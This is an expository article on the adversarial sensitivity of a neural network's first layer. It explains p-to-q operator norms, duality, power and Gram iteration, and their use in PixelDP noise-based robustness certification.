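# The sensitivity of a network's first layer: p-to-q operator norms, their relaxations, and noise-based certification

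## Perturbations, norms and linear layers

A neural network that classifies images takes in a list of numbers, one for each pixel or colour value, and passes them through a series of layers to produce a score for each possible label. The first layer is usually linear, so each of its outputs is a weighted sum of its inputs. Someone who wants to fool the network can change every pixel slightly, each in the direction given by the sign of its weight, so that the small changes add up to a large change in the sum. The largest change possible, for an input change of a given size, depends only on the layer's weights. Researchers need to know this maximum to guarantee that a prediction will hold. It is easy to compute under some definitions of "size" and, as far as anyone knows, intractable under others.

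An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses to make the network answer wrongly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They moved the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007, which is the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet, the classifier under attack, converts it to real numbers. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the pictures with the scores, which are 57.7% confidence in "panda" for the original and 99.3% in "gibbon" for the altered copy. A person cannot see any difference between the two pictures.

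Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity is enough to explain adversarial examples, which earlier explanations had attributed to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Suppose an attacker changes each of the n inputs to a weighted sum by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Every change then raises the sum, and the total rise is ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. This rise grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. With 784 inputs, weights all of magnitude 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the sum rises by 0.784. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically shift the sum by about 0.028, a twenty-eighth as much.

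The effect is large even in a model that computes a single weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model, a logistic regression, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits, and 99% after an attack that moved each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (a visible change, but people can still read the digits). The linear account is exact for a linear first layer, but it is a hypothesis for deep networks, which are not linear from end to end. The success of linear attacks that take little compute supports this hypothesis.

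### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation is usually called small if its p-norm is within a chosen bound, as in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018). For numbers x₁, …, xₙ and an exponent p of at least 1, the p-norm is (|x₁|^p + … + |xₙ|^p)^(1/p). With p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean length. As p grows, the entry with the largest absolute value dominates the sum, and the ∞-norm is defined as that absolute value.

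Each choice hands the attacker a different budget. Here are three changes to a grey image of 784 pixels, with black at 0 and white at 1:

| Change | 1-norm | 2-norm | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 pixels by 0.1 each | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All 784 pixels by 0.01 each | 7.84 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

A 1-norm budget of 1 allows only the change in the top row. It suits an attacker who alters a few pixels a lot, because small changes to many pixels quickly use up the budget. An ∞-norm budget of 0.01 allows only the change in the bottom row, since every pixel may change, but none by more than 0.01. The 2-norm falls between these, and a 2-norm budget of 1 allows all three changes. Lecuyer and colleagues compare spread-out changes to a shift in lighting and concentrated ones to a sticker on a road sign. For sticker-like changes, the literature also uses a "0-norm",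 which *Feature Squeezing* (2017) defines as the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each changed. It is not a true norm and is not used again here.

None of these norms accurately measures what people notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but still used the standard distances, mainly because earlier work had. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels by large amounts but leaves the picture looking much the same. So a guarantee in some norm covers only changes that are small in that norm, and an attacker may be able to make other changes.

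Every exponent p has a partner, the dual exponent p*, which satisfies 1/p + 1/p* = 1. The partner of 2 is 2 itself, and 1 and ∞ are partners of each other (counting 1/∞ as 0). Dual exponents matter because of Hölder's inequality. Write w·x for the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Then

|w·x| ≤ (p*-norm of w) × (p-norm of x).

For any weights w, some non-zero x makes the two sides equal, so the p*-norm of the weights is the most that the weighted sum can change per unit of input change in the p-norm. If w = (1, 2), an attacker with an ∞-norm budget of 1 does best by raising both inputs by 1, which increases the weighted sum by 3, the 1-norm of w. With a 2-norm budget of 1, the best attack moves the input in the direction of w and increases the sum by √5 ≈ 2.24. With a 1-norm budget of 1, the best attack changes only the input with the larger weight and increases the sum by 2. The attack on the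 logistic regression is the ∞-norm case, so it changes the weighted sum by ε times the 1-norm of the weights.

Norms also bound one another. For any x with n entries,

- ∞-norm ≤ 2-norm ≤ 1-norm;
- 2-norm ≤ √n × ∞-norm, and 1-norm ≤ √n × 2-norm.

More generally, when p is smaller than r, the p-norm is at least the r-norm and at most n^(1/p − 1/r) times it. For example, the 2-norm is at most √n times the ∞-norm, because if no entry is larger than M in absolute value, the n squares add up to at most nM², whose square root is √n·M. Equality holds when every entry has magnitude M, as when an attack moves every pixel by the full cap, so the factor √n cannot be reduced.

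The factor √n is also large for images. A 28×28 grey image has 784 entries, and √784 = 28. A 32×32 colour image has three values per pixel, 3072 in all, and √3072 ≈ 55.4. A proof that no change of 2-norm up to 0.5 alters a prediction also covers every change of ∞-norm up to 0.5/28 ≈ 0.018 on the grey image, which is between four and five steps of an 8-bit scale. On the colour image it covers changes up to about 0.009, a little over two steps. For the 299×299 colour images that Lecuyer and colleagues take from the ImageNet collection, √n is about 518 and the bound falls to a quarter of one step, so a reasonable guarantee in the 2-norm can be worthless in the ∞-norm.

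### Layers as matrices

A fully connected layer with n inputs and m outputs computes Wx + b. The matrix W has m rows and n columns of weights, and b is a list of constants, the biases. Row i holds the weights of output i, and column j holds what one unit of input j adds to each output. Compare the outputs for two inputs x and x′ and the biases cancel:

(Wx′ + b) − (Wx + b) = W(x′ − x).

The change in a linear layer's output depends only on the change in its input. The perturbation that changes the output most for one image changes it by the same amount for every other image, so a single number can describe the whole layer's sensitivity.

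The example matrix from here on is the 2×2 matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1). It turns the input change (1, 1) into (3, 2), and the input change (1, −1) into (−1, 4). Under an ∞-norm budget, the first output changes most when both inputs move in the same direction, and the second when they move in opposite directions, so no single perturbation maximizes both changes. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed the same conflict in classifiers with several outputs, where usually no single perturbation lines up with all the weight vectors. Hölder's inequality gives the worst case for one output, but with hundreds of outputs it can be hard to find the perturbation that most changes the output vector as a whole.

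A convolution, the usual first layer of an image network, slides a short list of weights called a kernel along the input and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Take the kernel (2, −1) and a signal of four numbers. The outputs are 2x₁ − x₂, 2x₂ − x₃ and 2x₃ − x₄, and the same layer as a matrix is

```
2  −1   0   0
0   2  −1   0
0   0   2  −1
```

Two weights fill six of the twelve entries, and the rest are zeros. Images work the same way once their pixels are put in a list, and the order of the list doesn't affect any p-norm. But the matrices are large. The network that Lecuyer and colleagues use for handwritten digits begins with 32 kernels of 5×5 weights, which is only 800 distinct weights, but the matrix has 784 columns and several thousand rows. Anything provable about matrices in general holds for both kinds of layer, so Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) treat them as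 one case in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey of how strongly networks react to input changes.

### Singular values and eigenvalues

The example matrix W maps the circle of inputs with 2-norm 1 to an ellipse. The half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes are the singular values of W, here about 3.19 and 2.19. In more dimensions, the sphere of unit inputs becomes an ellipsoid, possibly flat in some directions, and each flat direction counts as a singular value of zero. This follows from the singular value decomposition, a theorem which states that every matrix acts as a rotation (perhaps with a reflection), then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. Only the stretch can change a vector's Euclidean length, so the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, called the spectral norm of W, is its largest singular value.

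The singular values of W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where the transpose Wᵀ is the matrix whose rows are the columns of W. An eigenvalue of a square matrix A is a number λ such that Az = λz for some non-zero vector z. For the example matrix, WᵀW has rows (10, −1) and (−1, 5). Its eigenvalues are (15 ± √29)/2, or about 10.19 and 4.81, so the singular values of W are about 3.19 and 2.19. The direction that W stretches most is roughly (0.98, −0.19), which is close to a change in the first input alone.

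Those square roots exist because WᵀW never has a negative eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix A has no negative eigenvalues exactly when zᵀAz, the sum of all products zᵢAᵢⱼzⱼ, is at least zero for every vector z. Such a matrix is called positive semidefinite, and the graph of zᵀAz over all z is a bowl or a trough but never a saddle. WᵀW is positive semidefinite because zᵀWᵀWz is the squared length of Wz. So is the matrix of all products xᵢxⱼ of a vector's entries, for which the sum is (x·z)². The symmetric matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) is not positive semidefinite, although all its entries are positive, since its eigenvalues are 3 and −1, and z = (1, −1) gives a sum of −2. Positive semidefinite matrices appear later as the variables in the optimisation problems that give good upper bounds for the norms that are hard to compute.

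### Measured and certified robustness

One way to assess a network's robustness is to attack it and count how often the attack succeeds, but the count depends on the attack. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner wrote stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images. A successful attack of size 0.3 proves that the network is not robust at 0.3, so successful attacks give upper bounds on robustness. A failed attack does not prove that the network is robust, because another attack of the same size might succeed.

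Certified robustness means a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction. Wong and Kolter (2017) gave an early example in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They enclose all the internal values that a bounded perturbation can produce in the network in a larger, convex region, then look for the worst point of that region. If the worst point does not change the label, no perturbation within the bound can. The region also contains points that no such perturbation reaches, so the check catches all adversarial examples within the bound but may also flag some harmless inputs.

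For a single weighted sum w·x, the proof is just Hölder's inequality. A change to x with p-norm r lowers the sum by at most r times the p*-norm of w, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when w·x is positive, with w = (1, 2). The input (0.5, 0.5) scores 1.5, so the answer stays "yes" for every change smaller than 1.5/3 = 0.5 in the ∞-norm, 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.67 in the 2-norm, or 1.5/2 = 0.75 in the 1-norm. Each of these figures is a certified radius of the prediction, the size of input change, in a stated norm, up to which a proof rules out a different answer. The radius depends on both the input and the norm.

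Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some chosen size. If a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and 60 of those have a certified radius of 0.1 or more, its certified accuracy at 0.1 is 60%. The network's accuracy under the worst possible attack of that size lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the best known attack on the same images. A wide gap between these two figures may mean a weak attack or a loose certificate, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which.

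Some certification methods, including that of Lecuyer and colleagues, add random noise inside the network and bound how far the average scores can shift. Setting the amount of noise requires knowing the sensitivity of the layers before it, which is the largest factor by which they can enlarge a change in the input.

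## Sensitivity as an operator norm

Lecuyer and colleagues call their method PixelDP (they posted the paper in 2018 and published it in 2019). Write g for everything a PixelDP network computes before the noise enters, which may be one layer or several. With input changes measured in the p-norm and output changes in the q-norm, the sensitivity of g is

Δ(p,q) = maximum over all inputs x ≠ x′ of (q-norm of g(x) − g(x′)) / (p-norm of x − x′).

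If Δ(∞,2) = 4, an attacker who changes every pixel by at most 0.01 can shift the output of g by at most 0.04 in Euclidean distance. PixelDP adds noise in proportion to Δ(p,q), so this bound has to hold for every pair of inputs, including unrealistic images.

For a linear layer g(x) = Wx + b, the sensitivity equals the p→q operator norm of W, which is the largest q-norm of Wz over all z of p-norm at most 1. If two inputs differ by z = x − x′, their outputs differ by Wz whatever the biases are, so the ratio is the q-norm of Wz divided by the p-norm of z. Every non-zero z is the difference of some pair of inputs, so the maximum over pairs is a maximum over z. Scaling z by a positive constant doesn't change the ratio, so we can take z to have p-norm 1, where the ratio is the q-norm of Wz. Restricting pixels to values between 0 and 1 doesn't lower the maximum, because the differences z still point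 in every direction and the ratio depends only on direction.

The example matrix W, with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), shows how much the choice of norms matters. Take an input change that raises both inputs equally, and scale it to unit size in each norm in turn:

| Input change | Output change | 1-norm of output | 2-norm of output | ∞-norm of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), 1-norm 1 | (1.5, 1) | 2.5 | 1.80 | 1.5 |
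| (0.71, 0.71), 2-norm 1 | (2.12, 1.41) | 3.54 | 2.55 | 2.12 |
| (1, 1), ∞-norm 1 | (3, 2) | 5 | 3.61 | 3 |

The amplification ranges from 1.5 to 5, even though the matrix and the direction are the same throughout. Each figure is only a lower bound on the operator norm for its pair of norms, because the matrix may amplify another direction more. For example, the change (1, 0) has size 1 in all three norms and produces (1, 3), whose 1-norm is 4, compared with 2.5 in the top row.

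### Quantities that look similar

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is never below the spectral norm, so it can be used as an upper bound, but the bound can be loose. For the example matrix, the Frobenius norm is √15 ≈ 3.87 and the spectral norm is 3.19. For the 784×784 identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, the Frobenius norm is 28 and the spectral norm is 1.

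Lecuyer and colleagues write the 1→1 operator norm as ‖W‖₁,₁, but elsewhere the same symbol often means an entrywise norm, which takes the p-norm of each column and then the q-norm of the resulting list. With p = q = 1, the entrywise norm is the sum of the absolute entries, which is 7 for the example matrix, while the 1→1 operator norm is 4. Writing the operator norm with an arrow, as ‖W‖₁→₁, avoids the ambiguity.

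The word "sensitivity" comes from differential privacy, a framework for answering questions about a database without revealing any individual's record. Sensitivity there usually means the largest change in the answer when one record changes. For example, a count of people over 60 has sensitivity 1. The distance between two databases is the number of records in which they differ, regardless of the size of each difference. PixelDP instead uses a p-norm to measure the distance between two images, so a small change to one pixel produces a small distance, as Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*. The resulting guarantee concerns the image that the network is classifying and does not protect the privacy of people in the training data.

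Mathematicians call any upper bound on the ratio in Δ(p,q) a Lipschitz constant, and often reserve the name for the smallest such bound. Luo and colleagues note that using different norms for the input and output is non-standard in mathematics but useful for certification. In papers, "the Lipschitz constant of a network" usually refers to the ratio from the pixels to the final scores, not to the sensitivity of the first layer.

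Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, use "local Lipschitz constant" for the Lipschitz constant of a function restricted to a subset of inputs, such as a small ball around one image. A linear layer has the same constant on every ball. If the layer is followed by a ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values by zero and keeps the rest, the local constant can be smaller than the global one. Without biases, the example matrix sends the input (−1, 1) to (1, −4), and the ReLU turns this into (1, 0). The second output stays at zero for every input within a Euclidean distance of 4/√10 ≈ 1.26, so in that ball only the first row matters and the largest amplification from 2-norm to 2-norm is √5 ≈ 2.24, not 3.19. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) reports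 this pattern for layers of trained image networks, where its bounds are well below the spectral norm for small perturbations and approach it as the perturbations grow. A local constant can be used to certify the image it was computed for, but PixelDP uses one noise level for all inputs and so needs the global maximum.

### Duality

Write p* and q* for the dual exponents of p and q. Because some vector always makes Hölder's inequality an equality, the q-norm of a vector v is the largest value of y·v over all y of q*-norm at most 1. Applied to v = Wx, this makes the operator norm a maximum over two vectors at once:

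p→q norm of W = max of y·(Wx) over x with p-norm ≤ 1 and y with q*-norm ≤ 1.

Both y·(Wx) and (Wᵀy)·x are the sum of all products yᵢWᵢⱼxⱼ, so they are equal. Now fix y and choose the best x. By Hölder's inequality again, the result is the p*-norm of Wᵀy. Choosing the best y then gives the q*→p* norm of Wᵀ, and so

p→q norm of W = q*→p* norm of Wᵀ.

This is easy to check on the example matrix for p = ∞ and q = 2. The 2-norm of Wx is a convex function of x, so its maximum over the square of inputs with ∞-norm at most 1 lies at a corner. The corner (1, 1) gives √13 and (1, −1) gives √17, and the opposite corners give the same values, so the ∞→2 norm is √17 ≈ 4.12. By duality, the 2→1 norm of Wᵀ should also be √17. The unit vector y = (−1, 4)/√17, which points in the direction of the largest output, gives Wᵀy = (11, −6)/√17, whose 1-norm is 17/√17 = √17.

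Taking p and q from 1, 2 and ∞ gives nine operator norms, which duality reduces to six separate problems. Duality pairs 1→1 with ∞→∞, 1→2 with 2→∞, and ∞→2 with 2→1, and it maps each of 2→2, 1→∞ and ∞→1 to itself. An algorithm for one norm in a pair also works for the other when applied to the transposed matrix, and a hardness proof carries over in the same way.

### Layers in sequence

Suppose the noise enters after two layers, g₁ and then g₂. An input change of p-norm t becomes a change of r-norm at most Δ(p,r)·t after g₁, for any exponent r. The second layer multiplies this by at most its own Δ(r,q). Hence

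Δ(p,q) of both layers ≤ Δ(p,r) of g₁ × Δ(r,q) of g₂.

A ReLU adds nothing to the bound. For any two numbers s and t, max(0, s) and max(0, t) are no further apart than s and t, so a ReLU never increases the q-norm of a change, and its Δ(q,q) is 1. By the product rule with r = q, a linear layer followed by a ReLU therefore has sensitivity at most the p→q norm of W. Lecuyer and colleagues reach the same conclusion by claiming that a ReLU has sensitivity 1 for every choice of p and q among 1, 2 and ∞. This broader claim holds only when p is at most q. If n positive inputs all rise by 1, the change has ∞-norm 1 and 1-norm n, both before and after the ReLU, so Δ(∞,1) of a ReLU is n. Their bound still holds because it uses only the case r = q.

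Some other activations can slightly amplify changes in their input. Luo and colleagues list Lipschitz constants of about 1.13 for GELU and 1.1 for Swish, two smooth relatives of the ReLU. They list 1/4 for the sigmoid, where earlier work had given 1.

Multiplying the layers' sensitivities can greatly overestimate the sensitivity of the whole network, because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most always comes out along the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Together they return the input unchanged, so their joint sensitivity is 1 (with p = q), but the product rule gives 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs in a row, the joint sensitivity is still 1, while the product is 4¹⁰, just over a million.

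Bounds for real networks are similarly inflated. For AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers of weights, *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) gives a layer-by-layer bound of 3.62 × 10⁷ on the Lipschitz constant, which is probably well above the true value, according to the paper. A refinement that accounts for how neighbouring layers line up lowers the figure to approximately 5.45 × 10⁶. The first bound guarantees that a score moves by less than 1 only for input changes of Euclidean length below 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is too small to be of practical use.

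Training can keep the product small. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) did this in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* by constraining an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and found that the choice of norm affects the resulting model. In larger models, the constraint can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), a language model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The true constant may be far smaller, but a bound that large is useless for certification.

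Layers that rescale their input by a quantity computed from the data can have unbounded sensitivity. Many image networks begin by standardising each picture, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This turns a two-pixel picture (0.500, 0.501) into (−1, 1), and the same picture with its pixels swapped into (1, −1). An input change of 0.001 in the ∞-norm therefore changes the output by 2, an amplification of 2000. With a gap between the pixels ten times smaller, the amplification would be 20,000, and it grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so plain standardisation has no finite sensitivity. Lecuyer and colleagues removed this step from their networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, three collections of small colour images, and the undefended networks became more accurate on all three.

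Batch normalisation does something similar inside the network, using means and standard deviations from the current batch of training images. During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the others in its batch, so no fixed matrix describes the layer. After training, the layer normally uses stored averages instead. It is then a fixed scaling with an ordinary operator norm, but the scaling factor can be large where the stored standard deviation is small. Lecuyer and colleagues judged that such layers do not seem to suit this kind of bound.

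Standard self-attention, the operation by which a transformer lets each part of its input influence the others, has no finite global bound on its sensitivity, because its amplification grows with the size of the input. Yan and colleagues nevertheless tried adding the noise after the first attention block of an image transformer. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, accuracy stayed near the noise-free baseline at every noise level. This result certified no robustness, because the network had no enforced limit on its sensitivity before the noise, and training can enlarge a signal until the noise hardly disturbs it. Yan and colleagues therefore place the noise after the transformer's first layer, which is linear, in line with Lecuyer and colleagues' recommendation to add noise early in the network.

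### Upper bounds and lower estimates

Even for a single linear layer, a certificate is only as tight as the value used for the layer's sensitivity. Suppose the rest of a network provably keeps its answer as long as the output of the example matrix W moves by less than 1 in the 2-norm, and the attacker's perturbation is bounded in the ∞-norm. The certified radius is then 1 divided by the ∞→2 norm of W.

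The true norm is 4.12, which gives a radius of 0.243, but a local search can underestimate the norm. Suppose the search starts at (0.5, 0.5) and repeatedly adjusts the input to make the output longer. It reaches (1, 1), where the output has length √13 ≈ 3.61, and stops because every small move within the budget shortens the output. The resulting radius, 1/3.61 ≈ 0.277, is too large, because the change (0.26, −0.26) lies inside it and moves the output by 1.07.

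With two inputs, trying the other corner reveals the mistake, but a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Searching from more starting points can raise the estimate but cannot prove that it has reached the maximum. Latorre and colleagues accept such lower estimates as a general indication of how robust a network is, but insist on upper bounds for certificates. Lower estimates also help test an upper bound, because when the two are close, a better method can improve the bound only slightly.

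A radius computed from an upper bound on the norm is still valid. The 2-norm of an input with two entries is at most √2 times its ∞-norm, so the ∞→2 norm of the example matrix is at most √2 × 3.19 ≈ 4.52. This bound gives a radius of 0.221, which is smaller than necessary.

A loose bound can still ruin a defence, as Yan and colleagues found with image transformers. The first layer of their model splits the image into non-overlapping 4×4 patches and applies the same linear map to each. PixelDP's rule for convolutions bounds the 1→1 norm by summing the absolute values of all the weights for one colour channel. This is reasonable for a kernel that slides one pixel at a time, since every weight is then applied to each pixel. In the patch layer, each pixel occupies one position in one patch and is multiplied by only a sixteenth of those weights, so the rule can overstate the norm by a factor of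 up to 16. In one trained model, the true norm was 1.00 and the bound was 14.14.

PixelDP shrinks the weights during training until the bound equals 1, so a loose bound weakens the signal while the noise stays the same. At the lowest noise level, the network trained with the loose bound classified 28.87% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 70.83% for a network trained with the exact 1→1 norm and the same noise and training recipe. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a gap of 42 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

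## Norm pairs that can be computed exactly

An attacker with a 1-norm budget does best by spending all of it on one input. To see why, write Wⱼ for column j of W, so that Wx = x₁W₁ + … + xₙWₙ. By the triangle inequality,

q-norm of Wx ≤ |x₁| × (q-norm of W₁) + … + |xₙ| × (q-norm of Wₙ).

If x has 1-norm 1, the right-hand side is a weighted average of the columns' q-norms, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. Changing only the input that belongs to the largest column attains that value. Hence

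1→q norm of W = largest q-norm of a column of W.

The same answer follows from geometry. The q-norm of Wx is convex in x, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the region of allowed x. The region where x has 1-norm at most 1 has only 2n corners, each a change of +1 or −1 to a single input, while the region where x has ∞-norm at most 1 has 2ⁿ.

The columns of the example matrix are (1, 3) and (2, −1). Their 1-norms are 4 and 3, so the 1→1 norm is 4. Their Euclidean lengths are √10 and √5, so the 1→2 norm is √10 ≈ 3.162.

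The p→∞ norms are just as simple. The ∞-norm of an output change is the change in whichever output moves most, so we can find the worst case for each row of W separately and keep the largest. For a single row, Hölder's inequality gives the worst case as the row's p*-norm. Hence

p→∞ norm of W = largest p*-norm of a row of W.

The rows of the example matrix, (1, 2) and (3, −1), have 1-norms 3 and 4, so its ∞→∞ norm is 4. This equals its 1→1 norm only by coincidence. The row formula also follows from the column formula by duality.

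The spectral norm completes the list. Objois and Vladu (2025), in *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time*, name these three families as the known easy cases for arbitrary matrices. For the example matrix they give six of the nine norms with exponents 1, 2 and ∞:

| Input norm | Output 1-norm | Output 2-norm | Output ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 4 | 3.162 | 3 |
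| 2-norm | hard in general | 3.193 | 3.162 |
| ∞-norm | hard in general | hard in general | 4 |

PixelDP needs the first column for Laplace noise and the second for Gaussian noise. It can therefore compute the norm exactly for 1-norm attacks with either kind of noise and for 2-norm attacks with Gaussian noise only, but not for ∞-norm attacks with either kind.

### Power iteration

The row and column formulas take one pass through the weights. The spectral norm takes more work, and for a large matrix the usual method is power iteration. It starts from a random input direction x of length 1 and repeats four steps:

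1. Compute the output Wx and record its length as the current estimate.
2. Multiply the output by Wᵀ, which gives WᵀWx.
3. Rescale the result to length 1.
4. Use it as the new x.

Each round multiplies the part of x along a singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The part along the direction with the largest singular value grows fastest and eventually dominates x. On the example matrix, x goes from (1, 1) to (9, 4), then (86, 11), then (849, −31), and its direction approaches (0.98, −0.19). The successive estimates of the largest singular value are 2.550, 2.904, 3.109, 3.173, 3.188 and 3.192, compared with a true value of 3.193.

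All of these estimates are necessarily too low, because each is the amplification of one actual input. Stopping early gives a lower estimate, and using 2.904 as the sensitivity would overstate every certified radius by 10%.

The method converges faster when the gap between the two largest singular values is larger. In the example, their squares are 10.19 and 4.81, so the unwanted part of x shrinks by about half in each round, relative to the rest. If the two largest singular values differ by 0.1%, it shrinks by only about 0.2% per round. A small gap affects the estimate of the norm less than the direction, because the second direction then gives nearly as large a value as the first, but the last digits of the estimate still converge slowly. If the random start were exactly perpendicular to the top direction, the method would never find that direction.

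Training code often makes this problem worse by running only one round per training step to save time, as Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. One round may be enough to discourage large weights during training, but it is not enough for a certificate.

### A safe upper bound

A standard routine can compute all the singular values of a moderately sized matrix to machine precision. Gram iteration, an alternative that Delattre and colleagues proposed in 2023, is fast on graphics processors and gives an upper bound on the largest singular value at every step. It uses the Frobenius norm, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

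The Frobenius norm is loose because the smaller singular values add to it. Multiplying matrices together reduces their share. The singular values of WᵀW are the squares of those of W, so the square root of its Frobenius norm is the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of W's singular values. Multiplying the new matrix by its own transpose gives eighth powers, and so on. After k multiplications the bound is

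(σ₁^r + σ₂^r + …)^(1/r), with r = 2^(k+1),

where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of W. It can't fall below the largest of them, because the sum contains that value's own r-th power. As r grows, the largest term dominates and the bound closes in.

For the example matrix, the Frobenius norm of WᵀW is √127 ≈ 11.27. The bounds after zero, one, two and three multiplications are 3.873, 3.357, 3.212 and 3.1931. The last estimate from power iteration is 3.1916, so the true norm lies between 3.1916 and 3.1931.

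If a matrix has N non-zero singular values, the bound is at most N^(1/r) times the true norm, and it equals that maximum when the singular values are all the same. For 784 singular values, this factor is 28 at the start, 1.053 after six multiplications, and 1.007 after nine. When Delattre and colleagues compared methods on matrices, Gram iteration matched the reference value to numerical precision in fewer than 12 iterations, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000.

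In Gram iteration, the entries grow so quickly that a program must rescale the matrix at every step, then undo the rescaling at the end, or the result is no longer an upper bound. Gram iteration also has to store the product matrices, while power iteration only needs a way to multiply by W and Wᵀ. Storage is not a problem for a fully connected layer on small images, but a 299×299 colour image has 268,203 input values, and a square matrix of that size has about 72 billion entries.

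### Matrices without negative entries

When no weight is negative, many of the hard norms become easy to compute. Replacing each entry of x by its absolute value leaves the p-norm of x unchanged and can't reduce the size of any output, so some best x has no negative entries. With an ∞-norm budget, raising every input by the full amount is therefore optimal, and the ∞→q norm is the q-norm of the list of row sums. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) turns (1, 1) into (3, 4), so its ∞→2 norm is 5. The same argument works for an image with 784 pixels.

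For other exponents the best x is less obvious, but it can be found to any accuracy as long as p is at least q. Computing an operator norm means maximizing a convex function, which may have many separate peaks. Objois and Vladu explain a change of variables, due to Steinberg, that removes this difficulty. It sets uⱼ = xⱼ^p, so the entries of u are non-negative and sum to 1. The q-norm of Wx is a concave function of u, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

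For example, in the 2→1 case with non-negative weights and inputs, the 1-norm of the output is c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, where cⱼ is the sum of column j. In the new variables uⱼ = xⱼ², this becomes c₁√u₁ + … + cₙ√uₙ, which is concave because it is a sum of square roots with non-negative coefficients.

Boyd's generalised power iteration (1974) also finds the maximum. Each round computes Wx, raises its entries to the power q − 1, multiplies by Wᵀ, raises the entries of the result to the power 1/(p − 1), and rescales. When p = q = 2, both powers are 1, so this is ordinary power iteration. In *Approximating Matrix p-norms*, Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan (2010) gave the first proof that Boyd's method runs in polynomial time for non-negative matrices with p at least q.

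Their proof uses a pair of bounds that any positive x supplies. For p = q = 2, divide each entry of WᵀWx by the matching entry of x. The squared norm lies between the smallest and the largest of these ratios. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), WᵀW has rows (10, 5) and (5, 5):

| x | WᵀWx | Ratios | Bounds on the spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (15, 10) | 15, 10 | 3.162 to 3.873 |
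| (3, 2) | (40, 25) | 13.33, 12.5 | 3.536 to 3.651 |
| (8, 5) | (105, 65) | 13.125, 13 | 3.606 to 3.623 |

The true value is 3.618. For nonnegative matrices, unlike in the general case, power iteration also gives a valid upper bound on the norm. A single negative entry can invalidate this bound. If the last 1 in the example matrix is replaced with −1, x = (1, 1) gives the ratios 9 and 4, so the supposed upper bound is √9 = 3, but the norm is 3.193.

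Newer algorithms are much faster. Objois and Vladu's algorithm, published in March 2025, tests a guess V for the norm. In each round it enlarges the entries of x with the largest expected gain, until it either finds an x whose amplification is at least (1 − ε)V or proves that V is too high. Apart from logarithmic factors, its running time is proportional to s/(pε), where s is the number of non-zero weights and ε is the permitted relative error. The method in Pirazzini and Spielman's *A Fast and Accurate Algorithm for the p → q Norm* (2026) takes time s^(3/2)·log(1/ε), again up to logarithmic factors. It is faster than the earlier one when ε is below about 1/√s, which is 0.1% for a million non-zero weights. Their implementation ran up to 20 times faster than MOSEK, a commercial optimisation program.

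These algorithms are of little use for image classifiers, because trained first layers contain weights of both signs. For example, a kernel that detects edges needs a negative weight to subtract one pixel from its neighbour.

Some matrices with negative entries also qualify. Flipping the sign of an input or an output changes no p-norm, so a matrix qualifies if we can make it non-negative by flipping the signs of whole columns and rows. This works for the convolution with kernel (2, −1). Flipping every second input gives each output two weights of the same sign, and flipping the outputs whose weights are both negative then makes every entry non-negative. The example matrix can't be made non-negative this way because it has one negative entry and each flip changes two signs, so the number of negative entries stays odd.

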